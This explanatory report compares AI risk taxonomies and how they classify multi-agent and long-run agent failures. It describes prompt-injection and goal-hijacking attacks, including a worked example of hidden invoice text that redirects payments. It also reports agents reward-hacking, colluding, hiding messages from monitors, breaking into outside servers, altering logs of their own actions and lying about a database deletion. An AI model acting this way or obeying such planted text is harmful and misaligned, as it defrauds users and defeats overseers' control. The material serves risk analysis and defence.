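The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public collection of more than 1,700 AI risks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere copied them from 74 published frameworks and sorted them into categories. One category covers multi-agent risks, but none covers the risks of a long run by a single agent. The researchers put each risk in only one category. The July 2026 attack doesn't fit well into this scheme, because the agents both hacked their rewards and cooperated without permission.

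The repository has three parts, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The AI Risk Database lists the risks, with quotations and page numbers from the sources. The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by how, when and why they occur. The Domain Taxonomy groups them by type into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

### How the researchers built it

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven servers that host unpublished papers. The search and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 articles. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices put the most promising articles first, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant ones. They read 91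 documents in full and kept 43. By March 2025 they had added 22 more that experts recommended.

The team copied each category and subcategory of risk as its authors presented it. Each "risk" in the repository is therefore an entry from one framework, and several entries can describe the same danger. If ten frameworks each list privacy violations, the database contains at least ten privacy risks. A subdomain's share of the database shows how much framework writers have said about it, not how likely or harmful it is.

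Slattery and colleagues created the categories by starting from existing schemes and changing them wherever risks didn't fit. They adapted the Causal Taxonomy from a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the Domain Taxonomy from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary.

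The Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each risk. The shares below come from the 2025 edition of the paper, which covers 1,612 risks.

| Factor | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 41%, human 39%, other 20% |
| Intent | Is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, other 31% |
| Timing | Does it occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

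"Other" covers cases where the source is unclear and cases where two answers apply. If a careless company and a misbehaving agent cause a risk together, it can be coded as "Other", which records neither of them.

The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The last domain is the largest, with 26 percent of the risks, and contains most of the subdomains that are relevant to agents.

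The repository has grown in four versions, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists:

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Risks added (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The nine frameworks in Version 3 contributed about 67 risks each, compared with about 18 each for the original 43. The number of risks evidently depends a good deal on how finely a framework divides its subject. The additions in the table add up to about 1,870, more than the current total of 1,725, so they are only a rough guide.

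Version 4 appears to be the latest. In August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its resources still listed the December 2025 update as the most recent. The Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced plans for quarterly updates in 2025, but only two appeared that year.

### Subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks"

The website defines subdomain 7.6 as risks from interactions between agents. It attributes these risks to the agents' incentives, the structure of the system, or both. The table lists everything the definition includes under each source, with examples from earlier sections.

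| Source | What the definition names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Conflict | Two patients' agents each reserve five appointments, and both patients end up worse off |
| Incentives | Collusion | Two sellers' agents keep prices high |
| Structure | Cascading failures | A rumour about printer toner turns into an order for 400 cartridges |
| Structure | Selection pressures | Buyers' agents favour the first reply, so fast sellers do better than good ones |
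| Structure | New security vulnerabilities | A planted instruction passes from one agent to the next |
| Structure | Lack of shared information and trust | A buyer's agent can't prove how much it is able to pay, so a sale falls through |

The distinction is useful because the two sources call for different remedies. A fee for multiple reservations changes the patients' incentives, but it wouldn't help with the toner order, where all the agents already wanted the same thing. In that case, an agent needed to check the original source.

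The distinction doesn't hold in the last row. The seller's agent lacks information because the buyer's agent has a reason to lie about its limit, so incentives are as much a cause as structure.

The short definition also leaves out miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate although they share a goal. Slattery and colleagues include it in their longer description, alongside conflict and collusion. In their example, some driving models learned American conventions for letting emergency vehicles pass, and others learned Indian ones. When the models were put on the same road, they blocked traffic in 77.5 percent of scenarios, although they shared the goal of clearing the way. Someone who had only the short definition might classify this as a structural problem or a lack of skill.

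Correlated failure is harder to classify because agents can make the same error without interacting. On a strict reading, it belongs in subdomain 7.3 ("Lack of capability or robustness"), along with mistakes made by a single program.

MIT most likely added subdomain 7.6 with Version 3 in April 2025. It appears in the edition of the paper that accompanies Version 3. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, still uses an earlier edition of the taxonomy, which has 23 subdomains and lacks only 7.6. The longer description of 7.6 in the paper relies heavily on the February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues and adopts its three types of failure. That report probably led MIT to add the subdomain, since Slattery and colleagues create a category when new risks don't fit the old ones.

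Slattery and colleagues exclude documents that deal with only one category of risk, yet they included the Hammond report and coded everything in it within a single domain. Applied strictly, their rule might have excluded the report, and it could exclude other frameworks written only about agents.

In the Version 3 edition, multi-agent risks (7.6) account for 3 percent of the risks and appear in 5 percent of the documents, or three of 65. Three percent of the risks is between 35 and 56 entries, depending on rounding and on whether the total includes risks that the team could not classify, so the three documents supplied more than ten entries each on average. By contrast, competitive dynamics, meaning races between AI developers or states, accounts for 1 percent of the risks but appears in 21 percent of the documents. Few general frameworks covered multi-agent risks by early 2025, but those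 that did divided them into many separate entries. Version 4 added a research agenda that covers multi-agent safety failures, so the number of entries has probably risen.

### Where do the risks of long runs go?

The repository has no subdomain for action over many steps. The harms that arise in long runs are spread over at least five others:

| What happens during the run | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|
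| Small errors build up until the task fails | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness |
| The agent hacks its reward or exceeds its permissions | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| The agent uses its hacking skills to get into outside systems | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
| People hand over decisions they should have made themselves | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
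| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |

All five subdomains also contain risks unrelated to long runs. Subdomain 7.3 includes any AI system that performs badly on unfamiliar data, even if it makes only one prediction. Subdomain 5.2 is mostly about people who feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape their own lives, which is a very different problem from a programmer approving commands out of fatigue.

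The Causal Taxonomy has no field for how much an agent may do before a person can intervene, how many steps it takes or how many agents are involved. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong date for her appointment gets the same codes as an agent that wrongly moves several hundred appointments, even though only the agent took an action that an approval prompt could have stopped. Both cases are coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and both fall under subdomain 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness).

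A hospital that wanted to review the risks of unattended agents would therefore struggle to find them. If it filtered the Version 3 data for unintentional risks that AI causes after deployment, it would get about 15 percent of the risks, or roughly 200 entries, many of them about chatbots and image generators. It could instead search for the word "agent", since the database keeps the original wording, but it would miss entries that describe the same problem in other words.

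Leaving these fields out is defensible because Slattery and colleagues code each risk as its source presents it, and general frameworks rarely specify how many steps a system takes. Even intent was unclear or mixed in 31 percent of the risks. A field for the number of steps would probably be blank for most of them, and filling it in would require the guesswork the team set out to avoid. There is less reason to omit the fields for real incidents, because investigators can often count the steps and agents from the logs.

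### Three cases

MIT's incident tracker and the AI Incident Database both apply these categories to actual events. The table below applies them to three cases from earlier sections. The second case assumes that two real shops use the pricing agents, because an agent in a laboratory experiment has not been deployed.

| | Coding agent deletes a database | Two pricing agents keep prices high | July 2026 attack |
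|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | AI | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment |
| Domain | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Subdomain | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Strongest alternative | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Share of Version 3 risks with the same three causal codes | 15% | 5% | Less than 2% |

In the first case, the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database looks like a reliability failure. But Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, so a coder could argue that it acted against its user's goals and choose 7.1. The right category depends on whether the agent lost track of the instruction or disregarded it, and nobody outside Replit has good evidence either way. Another coder might record the entity as human, because the company had left live data within the agent's reach. If the source blamed both the agent and the company,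 the coder would have to choose "other".

The pricing case fits fairly clearly in subdomain 7.6, whose definition mentions collusion. Intent is harder to code because the repository defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but doesn't specify who has to expect it. The GPT-4 agents in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues often wrote about avoiding price wars, so high prices were an expected outcome for the agents. An owner who had asked only for long-run profit might not have expected them. "Intentional" seems the better code here because the entity is the AI, but it could mislead a regulator into thinking that the shops had planned the high prices.

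If the owners had planned it, the entity would be coded as human, and the risk might belong under fraud and manipulation. That subdomain is 4.3 in the paper and 4.2 on the website, and cyberattacks are the reverse, so anyone who combines the two sources by number will mix them up. A coder who cared most about the customers' losses might choose 6.1, which covers unfair distribution of benefits.

The July 2026 attack is the hardest to classify. Slattery and colleagues interpret deployment as use by end users rather than only by developers, so an incident in OpenAI's own tests counts as pre-deployment. But some of the agents ran on a model the public could already use, so a strict coder could choose "other". A reader could not learn from either label that agents still in testing had broken into another company's servers, a kind of harm people usually associate with released products.

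On intent, many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task and carried on, so they expected the intrusion even though OpenAI did not. Several subdomains could apply. Of the four patterns OpenAI identified, reward hacking appears by name in the definition of 7.1, and persistence on impossible tasks arguably fits there too. Unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals fit 7.6, which covers collusion. The agents' hacking skills point to 7.2, and the flaw in OpenAI's software store points to 2.2. The best single choice is 7.6, because without the message board one agent's discovery would not have reached hundreds of others. But someone who thought the decisive mistake was training models to cheat could reasonably prefer 7.1.

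Few of the frameworks seem to cover an AI that intentionally causes harm before deployment. Fewer than 2 percent of the Version 3 risks fit that description. Reported events in the AI Incident Database show a similar pattern, with 22 of 988 classified as pre-deployment, though outsiders rarely hear about what goes wrong in a company's tests.

### The cost of one category per risk

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, giving the example of AI-generated disinformation, which is both misinformation and misuse. They still place each risk in only the most relevant subdomain, which makes the data easy to count and lets the shares add up to 100 percent.

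However, a search finds only the primary label. If a coder files the July attack under 7.1, it won't appear in a list of multi-agent risks, and if the coder chooses 7.6, a reader studying reward hacking will miss it. The count for 7.6 may be too low for the same reason, since a coder could easily have filed an older framework's entry on, say, trading programs that destabilise a market under another label. Only one reviewer coded each risk, so no one can tell from the data how often a second would have disagreed.

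Broad categories can also attract most of the cases. The program that assigns codes in the AI Incident Database placed 261 incidents in domain 7, and 253 of those (97 percent) in subdomain 7.3. AI systems do often fail through a lack of skill, and many of these incidents are older than today's agents, but a label applied this widely does little to distinguish the incidents in the domain.

Allowing a second subdomain for each risk would be an easy improvement. The Replit deletion could then be classified under both 7.3 and 7.1, and the July attack under both 7.6 and 7.1. The shares would no longer add up to 100 percent, but readers could find a risk under either heading.

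### What governance documents cover

MIT has used the taxonomy to find out which risks laws and policies address. In April 2026, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported results for more than 1,000 documents in CSET's AGORA dataset. A language model rated how well each document covers each subdomain.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains covered in the fewest documents. The others were AI welfare, the devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. The subdomains with the widest coverage were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, privacy, transparency and lack of capability or robustness. MIT suggests that the difference in coverage may reflect how mature each topic is in policy discussions, or how easily it fits concepts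 regulators already use.

The dataset consists mostly of proposed documents from the United States, many of them federal, so it is a poor guide to other countries. The language model also tended to overstate how much documents covered when they used governance terms. This probably inflated the figure for governance failure, but it is unlikely to explain a low figure for multi-agent risks.

Multi-agent harm may be illegal despite the low coverage. AGORA collects documents about AI, but a general law against breaking into computers can apply to what agents do without mentioning them. A security rule may also reduce the risk of injections that pass between agents, even if it counts only towards subdomain 2.2. The mapping does show that, at least in these documents, few lawmakers and officials have addressed interaction between agents as a separate problem.

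### What 272 experts believe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the same 24 subdomains to ask experts which risks matter most. They ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The survey included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

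The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

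Multi-agent risks ranked below the top group on every measure:

| Measure | Highest-rated risks | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity without new safeguards, out of 5 | 3.44 to 3.49 for the top five | No higher than 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards | 11 to 12% for the top five | Between 5 and 10% |
| Experts naming it among their three main concerns | 21.6 to 26.8% for the top five | No more than 21.6% |

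The limits in the last column follow from the survey's overall results. For example, even with safeguards, the chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for all 24 risks and exceeded 10 percent for only five, which did not include multi-agent risks. MIT's interactive chart, *Severity Rankings*, shows the full distribution for each subdomain.

The 5 to 10 percent chance of a catastrophe from multi-agent systems over five years is a summary of expert judgment. Nobody has a record of such periods from which to calculate a frequency. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An average can also hide deep disagreement. If 90 experts gave a risk a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and 10 gave it 52 percent, the mean would be 7 percent, even though no expert gave that estimate.

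The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than forecasters with a good record do. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and each expert rated the areas they knew best, where their concern may be greatest. The researchers found their estimates broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten, which is too rough to distinguish 5 percent from 10 percent.

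The scale adds to the uncertainty because two experts could both record a catastrophe while imagining different events. One might have imagined trading agents that cause a $100 billion loss, and the other military agents that start a war. The description of pragmatic safeguards was deliberately brief, so the experts may also have had quite different policies in mind.

The survey's supplement says the 24 subdomains were designed to be mutually exclusive, although Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not. The experts' comments suggest that they did not treat the subdomains as separate. One called multi-agent systems "a catalyst of other risks" rather than a risk in their own right. Another expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too much to turn them off, but described this as a way 5.2, loss of human agency, could happen. A third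 listed 7.6 among the main concerns but called it "Ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals".

Other comments about large numbers of agents appear under different subdomains. One expert, while rating 7.1, expected a growing ecosystem of narrow agents to cause many small misalignments. Another feared that 100 or 200 linked agents would operate across continents with nobody able to audit them, a comment the supplement lists under 7.4, lack of transparency. The rating for 7.6 may therefore understate how much these experts worry about agents that interact. They also gave that rating before July 2026, when a real case became available to consider.

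## What do taxonomies made for agents add?

Taxonomies made for agents separate problems that the MIT repository groups into a single multi-agent subdomain, and some also help identify which check a system is missing. But they focus on interaction and attacks, so they are less useful for an agent that works alone and makes ordinary mistakes over a long run.

### Failures between agents, and their causes

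*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate when people don't want them to).

Collusion between models can also defeat safety methods that use one model to check another. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 managed 26 percent of the time to send hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing.

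They also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another doesn't | A buyer's agent rejects a sound used car because it can't trust the seller's description |
| Network effects | The connections between agents change how the whole group behaves | Bots meant to improve an online forum talked to one another and sidelined the human members |
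| Selection pressures | Training, competition or users' choices favour some kinds of behaviour | When simulated agents inherited successful strategies, Claude agents kept cooperating, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops or sudden changes | Two booksellers' programs raised a textbook's price to more than $23 million |
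| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't take back dangerous ones | The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, which left little chance to stop a mistaken one |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Moderation bots that each try only to increase engagement together shift users' political views (a hypothetical case) |
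| Multi-agent security | The presence of many agents creates new ways to attack | A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either alone |

The risk factors are needed because the three failure types describe agents that pursue their goals competently. Incompetence and security weaknesses can cause harm without any of these failures. Five of the report's 13 case studies involve only risk factors, including the 2010 flash crash and the manipulated image that spread harmful instructions among agents.

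Emergent agency is the only factor whose section has no case study, because Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The July 2026 attack may be such an example, since the group continued its research after individual agents had finished. But most agents seem to have joined to further their own tasks, so it is unclear whether the group had a goal of its own.

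Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way, including misalignment. They argue that most earlier work already deals with single systems, and that making each agent safe will not necessarily prevent failures between agents. They don't consider the excluded risks less important. The exclusion keeps the taxonomy focused, but it can leave out part of a real incident. In the July attack, the taxonomy would cover the agents' use of the message board but not each agent's reward hacking.

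### When one organisation controls every agent

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a narrower case, in which a single organisation configures and deploys all the agents. They wrote the report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. One of their examples is a company where a personnel agent processes new employees, an IT agent gives them access to computer systems and a finance agent sets up their pay. The six failure modes in the report could affect these agents as follows:

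- Cascading reliability failures: the personnel agent enters the wrong start date, and the other two act on it.
- Inter-agent communication failures: the IT and finance agents keep asking each other for an employee number that neither has.
- Monoculture collapse: all three agents run on similar models and misread the same unusual contract. This is a form of correlated failure.
- Conformity bias: the finance agent has the right salary but changes it to match the wrong figure the others are using.
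- Deficient theory of mind: the IT agent wrongly assumes that the personnel agent has checked the employee's identity.
- Mixed motive dynamics: the personnel agent has a target for speed, so it sends incomplete forms that the finance agent must spend time correcting.

Reid and colleagues' categories overlap with those in MAST, the taxonomy of failed multi-agent runs, but they are meant for identifying possible failures before they happen.

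A single governing body can choose the models, set common rules for messages and test all the agents together before using them, whereas nobody has that control over agents that meet in an open market. Agents under a single body can still conflict, because its departments may give them incompatible targets.

Reid and colleagues focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones because they judged in July 2025 that most risks to organisations came from agents' limited abilities. A year later, some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered records of their own actions, although OpenAI controlled all of them. Controlling how agents are set up is also not enough if the organisation doesn't know what channels the agents have found.

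### Attacks on agents

Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its AI Red Team, whose members attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Version 1, published in April 2025, drew on interviews with practitioners, analysis of possible attacks and some early experience. It separated failures unique to agents, such as agent impersonation, from older problems that agents make worse. One of the older problems is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what a system stores for later use.

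Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes Version 2, from June 2026, which added seven categories:

| Added category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from an outside supplier contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to be part of the task redirect the agent to the attacker's goal |
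| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions, and a coordinator doesn't check |
| Computer use agent visual attack | A screen contains instructions for the agent that a person would not notice |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong |
| MCP/plugin abuse | An attacker exploits plugins or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools |
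| Capability/architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it asks for approval |

The update came partly because agent software had spread faster than security work on it. Microsoft cites an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, the platform for personal agents, shortly after its launch in January 2026. People also found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace.

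The update also draws on a year of testers' attacks on deployed agents. Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore reviewers down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, a message from outside led to a serious breach, such as stolen data, even though no one using the agent had done more than start it. Testers often prepared for an attack just by asking the agent about its tools.

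These findings are stronger evidence than the interviews behind Version 1, but Microsoft gives frequencies only as "high" or "very high", so readers can't calculate a success rate. The tests also show what skilled attackers can do, but not how often criminals do it. Microsoft reports that the tests disproved some of its earlier predictions, but its announcement doesn't specify which.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security weaknesses, has a separate Top 10 for agents. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and was still current a year later. OWASP (2025) describes it as a list of the most critical security risks for agents, developed with more than 100 experts. The incidents in the last column come from the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

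| Category | What happens | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text gives an agent someone else's objective | EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An agent gains authority it should not have | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component alters an agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
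| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or repeats messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault or attack spreads through linked agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A misleading output persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
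| 10. Rogue agents | A misaligned or compromised agent departs from its purpose | Replit |

Categories 7 and 8, the two that deal most directly with interaction between agents, are among those without a named incident. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates cascading failure with a hypothetical case in which a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack and other agents respond by shutting down services.

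The Replit agent is a questionable example of a rogue agent. Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as autonomous insider threats and quotes Replit's chief executive as saying the agent hid the database deletion and lied about it. The agent did give a false account, but that is weak evidence of intent. "Tool misuse" might be a more accurate label, although that category mainly concerns attackers who manipulate an agent, and nobody had manipulated this one.

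### Locating the failure

The taxonomy by Ma and colleagues starts from a rule that an organisation needs its agents to preserve, such as a limit on total compensation for one customer. It then asks where contact between agents caused the rule to fail. Its 13 risks fall into five families, according to whether agents are repeating small actions, reviewing work, handing over information, delegating tasks or choosing who should do a task. Ma and colleagues count something as an interaction failure only if four conditions hold:

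1. They can identify a boundary between agents, such as a handoff or a review.
2. The interaction there caused the problem, made it worse, authorised it or let it continue.
3. The organisation's rule was broken at the relevant point in the workflow.
4. Particular steps in the record connect the interaction to the broken rule.

The conditions prevent investigators from blaming interaction just because several agents were present. Requiring evidence in this form also made an AI auditor's reports easier to check. With the full procedure, 80 of its 81 findings cited steps that existed in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free-form reports. In a set of 100 runs, the auditor found all 44 failures of the kinds being tested, but it also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. Some of those may have been real problems of another kind, so this doesn't establish a false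 alarm rate.

The main experiments cover 1,158 runs but only five of the 13 risks. In one test, agents had to choose a reviewer for a contract. They passed over the reviewer who had access to the necessary company policy in 149 of 240 runs, often favouring confidence over the ability the task required.

No model was safest on all five risks, and a model's ranking on one risk poorly predicted its ranking on another. This supports testing the risks separately, although each model had only 6 to 24 runs per risk, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

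### How the taxonomies compare

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Evidence | Long runs | Interaction | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Failures and their causes | Three historical events and ten experiments | Excluded if only one agent is involved | Central, including agents with different principals | Researchers and policymakers |
| Reid and colleagues | Faults | Expert analysis and published research | Only as part of failures between agents | Central, within one organisation | Managers and risk specialists |
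| Microsoft | Attacks and the faults they exploit | Interviews, then a year of red teaming | Contaminated sessions and poisoned memory | False claims between agents | Security engineers and testers |
| OWASP | Mostly attacks, with some faults | Expert consultation and incidents | Poisoned memory | Forged messages and cascading failures | Developers, security staff and decision-makers |
| Ma and colleagues | Broken organisational rules and where they failed | Simulated runs for five of 13 risks | Traces a failure across steps and agents | Central, within an organisation | Researchers and organisations with full logs |

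None of the taxonomies classifies incidents mainly by harm, although Ma and colleagues separately record whether a failure reaches the final outcome. The taxonomies also lack a specific category for small errors that build up when one agent works alone for a long time. Microsoft's "session context contamination" sounds similar but requires an attacker. The risk types that Al Hasan and Biswas drew from bug reports are more useful for this buildup of errors, since they include forgetting earlier limits and falsely claiming to have checked something.

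### One incident, five descriptions

Suppose a firm uses one agent to handle purchasing and another to pay invoices.

1. An attacker emails a false invoice in a supplier's name. Hidden text instructs any agent that reads it to save a new bank account and report that the finance team has verified it.
2. The purchasing agent saves the account in the supplier's record. It asks the payment agent to pay £18,000 and adds that the finance team has verified the change.
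3. The payment agent may pay up to £20,000 without approval. It accepts the claim and sends the money.
4. A month later the supplier sends a real invoice for £6,000. The purchasing agent copies the bank account from the record, and this payment goes to the attacker too.

| Taxonomy | Closest categories | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Multi-agent security and network effects | Why the purchasing agent followed the hidden text, which could also happen to an agent working alone |
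| Reid and colleagues | Cascading reliability failure and deficient theory of mind | The attacker |
| Microsoft | Prompt injection, goal hijacking, inter-agent trust escalation and memory poisoning | The same false claim if it had come from a mistake |
| OWASP | Agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and cascading failures | Which agent should have verified the account |
| Ma and colleagues | Responsibility diffusion, or a change in the status of information during a handoff | How the attacker got the instruction into the system |

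Microsoft's categories cover the attack most fully, from the hidden text to the second payment. One category, inter-agent trust escalation, doesn't quite fit because it describes a coordinator that believes a false claim, and the payment agent isn't a coordinator.

In the OWASP list, "insecure inter-agent communication" fits the incident only if secure communication includes checking whether a message's content is true. The purchasing agent really did send the message, so a digital signature would have confirmed it as authentic. If a finance clerk had approved the payment because of the claim, the incident would fall under "human-agent trust exploitation" instead. One of Sotiropoulos's examples is almost the same, with a person approving a fraudulent supplier payment after an AI assistant says that it has met the policy requirements. The missing check is the same whether a person or an agent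 accepts the claim.

The approach of Ma and colleagues leads most directly to that check. Before paying, the payment agent should compare the account with a source that the purchasing agent can't change. This would work whether the false claim came from an attacker or a misread email. But responsibility diffusion, in which no agent takes charge of verification, is one of the eight risks they have not tested.

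The table has no category for the payment agent's permission to spend £20,000 without approval, although that permission determined how much the firm could lose. A £5,000 limit would have held both payments until someone approved them.

### Overlap, severity and choice

Many categories describe the same problem under different names. Goal hijacking, supply chain attacks and memory poisoning appear in both security taxonomies. Reid and colleagues' "monoculture collapse" is part of what Hammond and colleagues call network effects. Anyone who adds up incidents from several taxonomies will therefore count some more than once.

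The overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems because the taxonomies influenced one another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier work and that two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team reviewed the Top 10. Ma and colleagues drew on both MAST and the Hammond report.

A risk's place in a taxonomy doesn't establish how severe it is. "Most critical" in the OWASP list is a collective expert judgement, and neither the launch post nor Sotiropoulos's slides give a probability or expected loss for any category. Reid and colleagues avoid rating severity because it depends on where an organisation uses its agents. The rates in Ma and colleagues' tests don't measure severity either, because each comes from a simulation built to test one rule. Agents exceeded the compensation limit about three times as often as they misled a customer about a discount,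 but the first problem isn't necessarily three times as serious.

Microsoft's taxonomy is the best starting point for a security team testing a product because its categories follow the stages of an attack. The OWASP list is better as a shared checklist for developers, buyers and managers. A firm that plans to connect its own agents can use Reid and colleagues' six failure modes to look for accidents that a security review would miss. If the firm keeps detailed logs, Ma and colleagues' four conditions can help it find the faulty handoff after an incident. The Hammond taxonomy is the most useful for regulators and researchers who deal with agents belonging to different principals, because it is the only one of the five that treats conflict and collusion between agents as central.

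## How can multi-agent systems be made safer, and who answers for the harm they do?

Organisations can make a group of agents safer by testing the agents together, limiting what they can do as a group and recording who authorised each action. When harm still occurs, it is often unclear who should pay, because several agents and companies may have contributed to it.

Testing each agent separately misses failures that depend on the others, such as the compensation payments that together exceeded a shared limit in the simulation by Ma and colleagues. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it has already read and done. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may act completely differently after several rounds of interaction, and that testers cannot explore every possible history by hand.

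### Testing in four stages

In their report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing. Each stage exposes the organisation to more possible harm than the last, so that it can find problems while they are easy to fix.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Agents do simplified tasks in an invented environment | How errors spread, and what changes as agents are added | Problems that need more tools, messier documents or longer runs |
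| 2. Sandboxed testing | Agents work under realistic conditions, in isolation | Whether the earlier findings hold up | Differences between the copy and the real business |
| 3. Pilot | Agents do a limited amount of real work under close supervision | How they deal with real customers and documents | Coordination problems that the supervisors prevent |
| 4. Monitored deployment | Agents do the full job | Rare failures and gradual changes | Problems that nobody measures or reports |

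A simulation should use the same models, instructions and tools as the real system. Rewording an instruction or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, which needs testing again. Agents can also act differently from one run to the next, so testers have to run every simulation more than once.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between a simulation and real use. If 2 of 1,000 simulated orders fail and the factor is five, the firm should expect about 1 percent of real orders to fail. The factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is. Multiplying doesn't help when the simulation produces no failures, because the result is still zero. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate in simulation could still be about 1 percent, so a cautious firm would apply the factor to that figure and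 plan for 5 percent.

Testers can try to provoke rare failures, for example by adding a malfunctioning agent or withholding information from an agent that needs it. Reid and colleagues want the testers to be independent of the developers, who have a deadline to meet, or to be rewarded for finding real problems.

The second stage depends on the sandbox working, and OpenAI's did not keep its agents apart in July 2026. A pilot can mislead if it is supervised too closely. If a clerk completes every unfinished form that one agent sends another without reporting it, the problem will appear only after the firm removes the clerk. Gradually reducing supervision during the pilot would help expose such problems.

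A firm also needs to test its repairs. Ma and colleagues had AI agents diagnose and repair five simulated workflows, then ran each repaired version 20 times. The failure that the repair targeted still occurred in 3 of the 100 runs. This is encouraging, but each repair was tested with only one model, and a workflow that didn't fail in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent. An AI auditor also reported 30 other possible problems in the repaired workflows, so fixing one fault did not make a workflow safe in general.

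### Ten principles for managing agents

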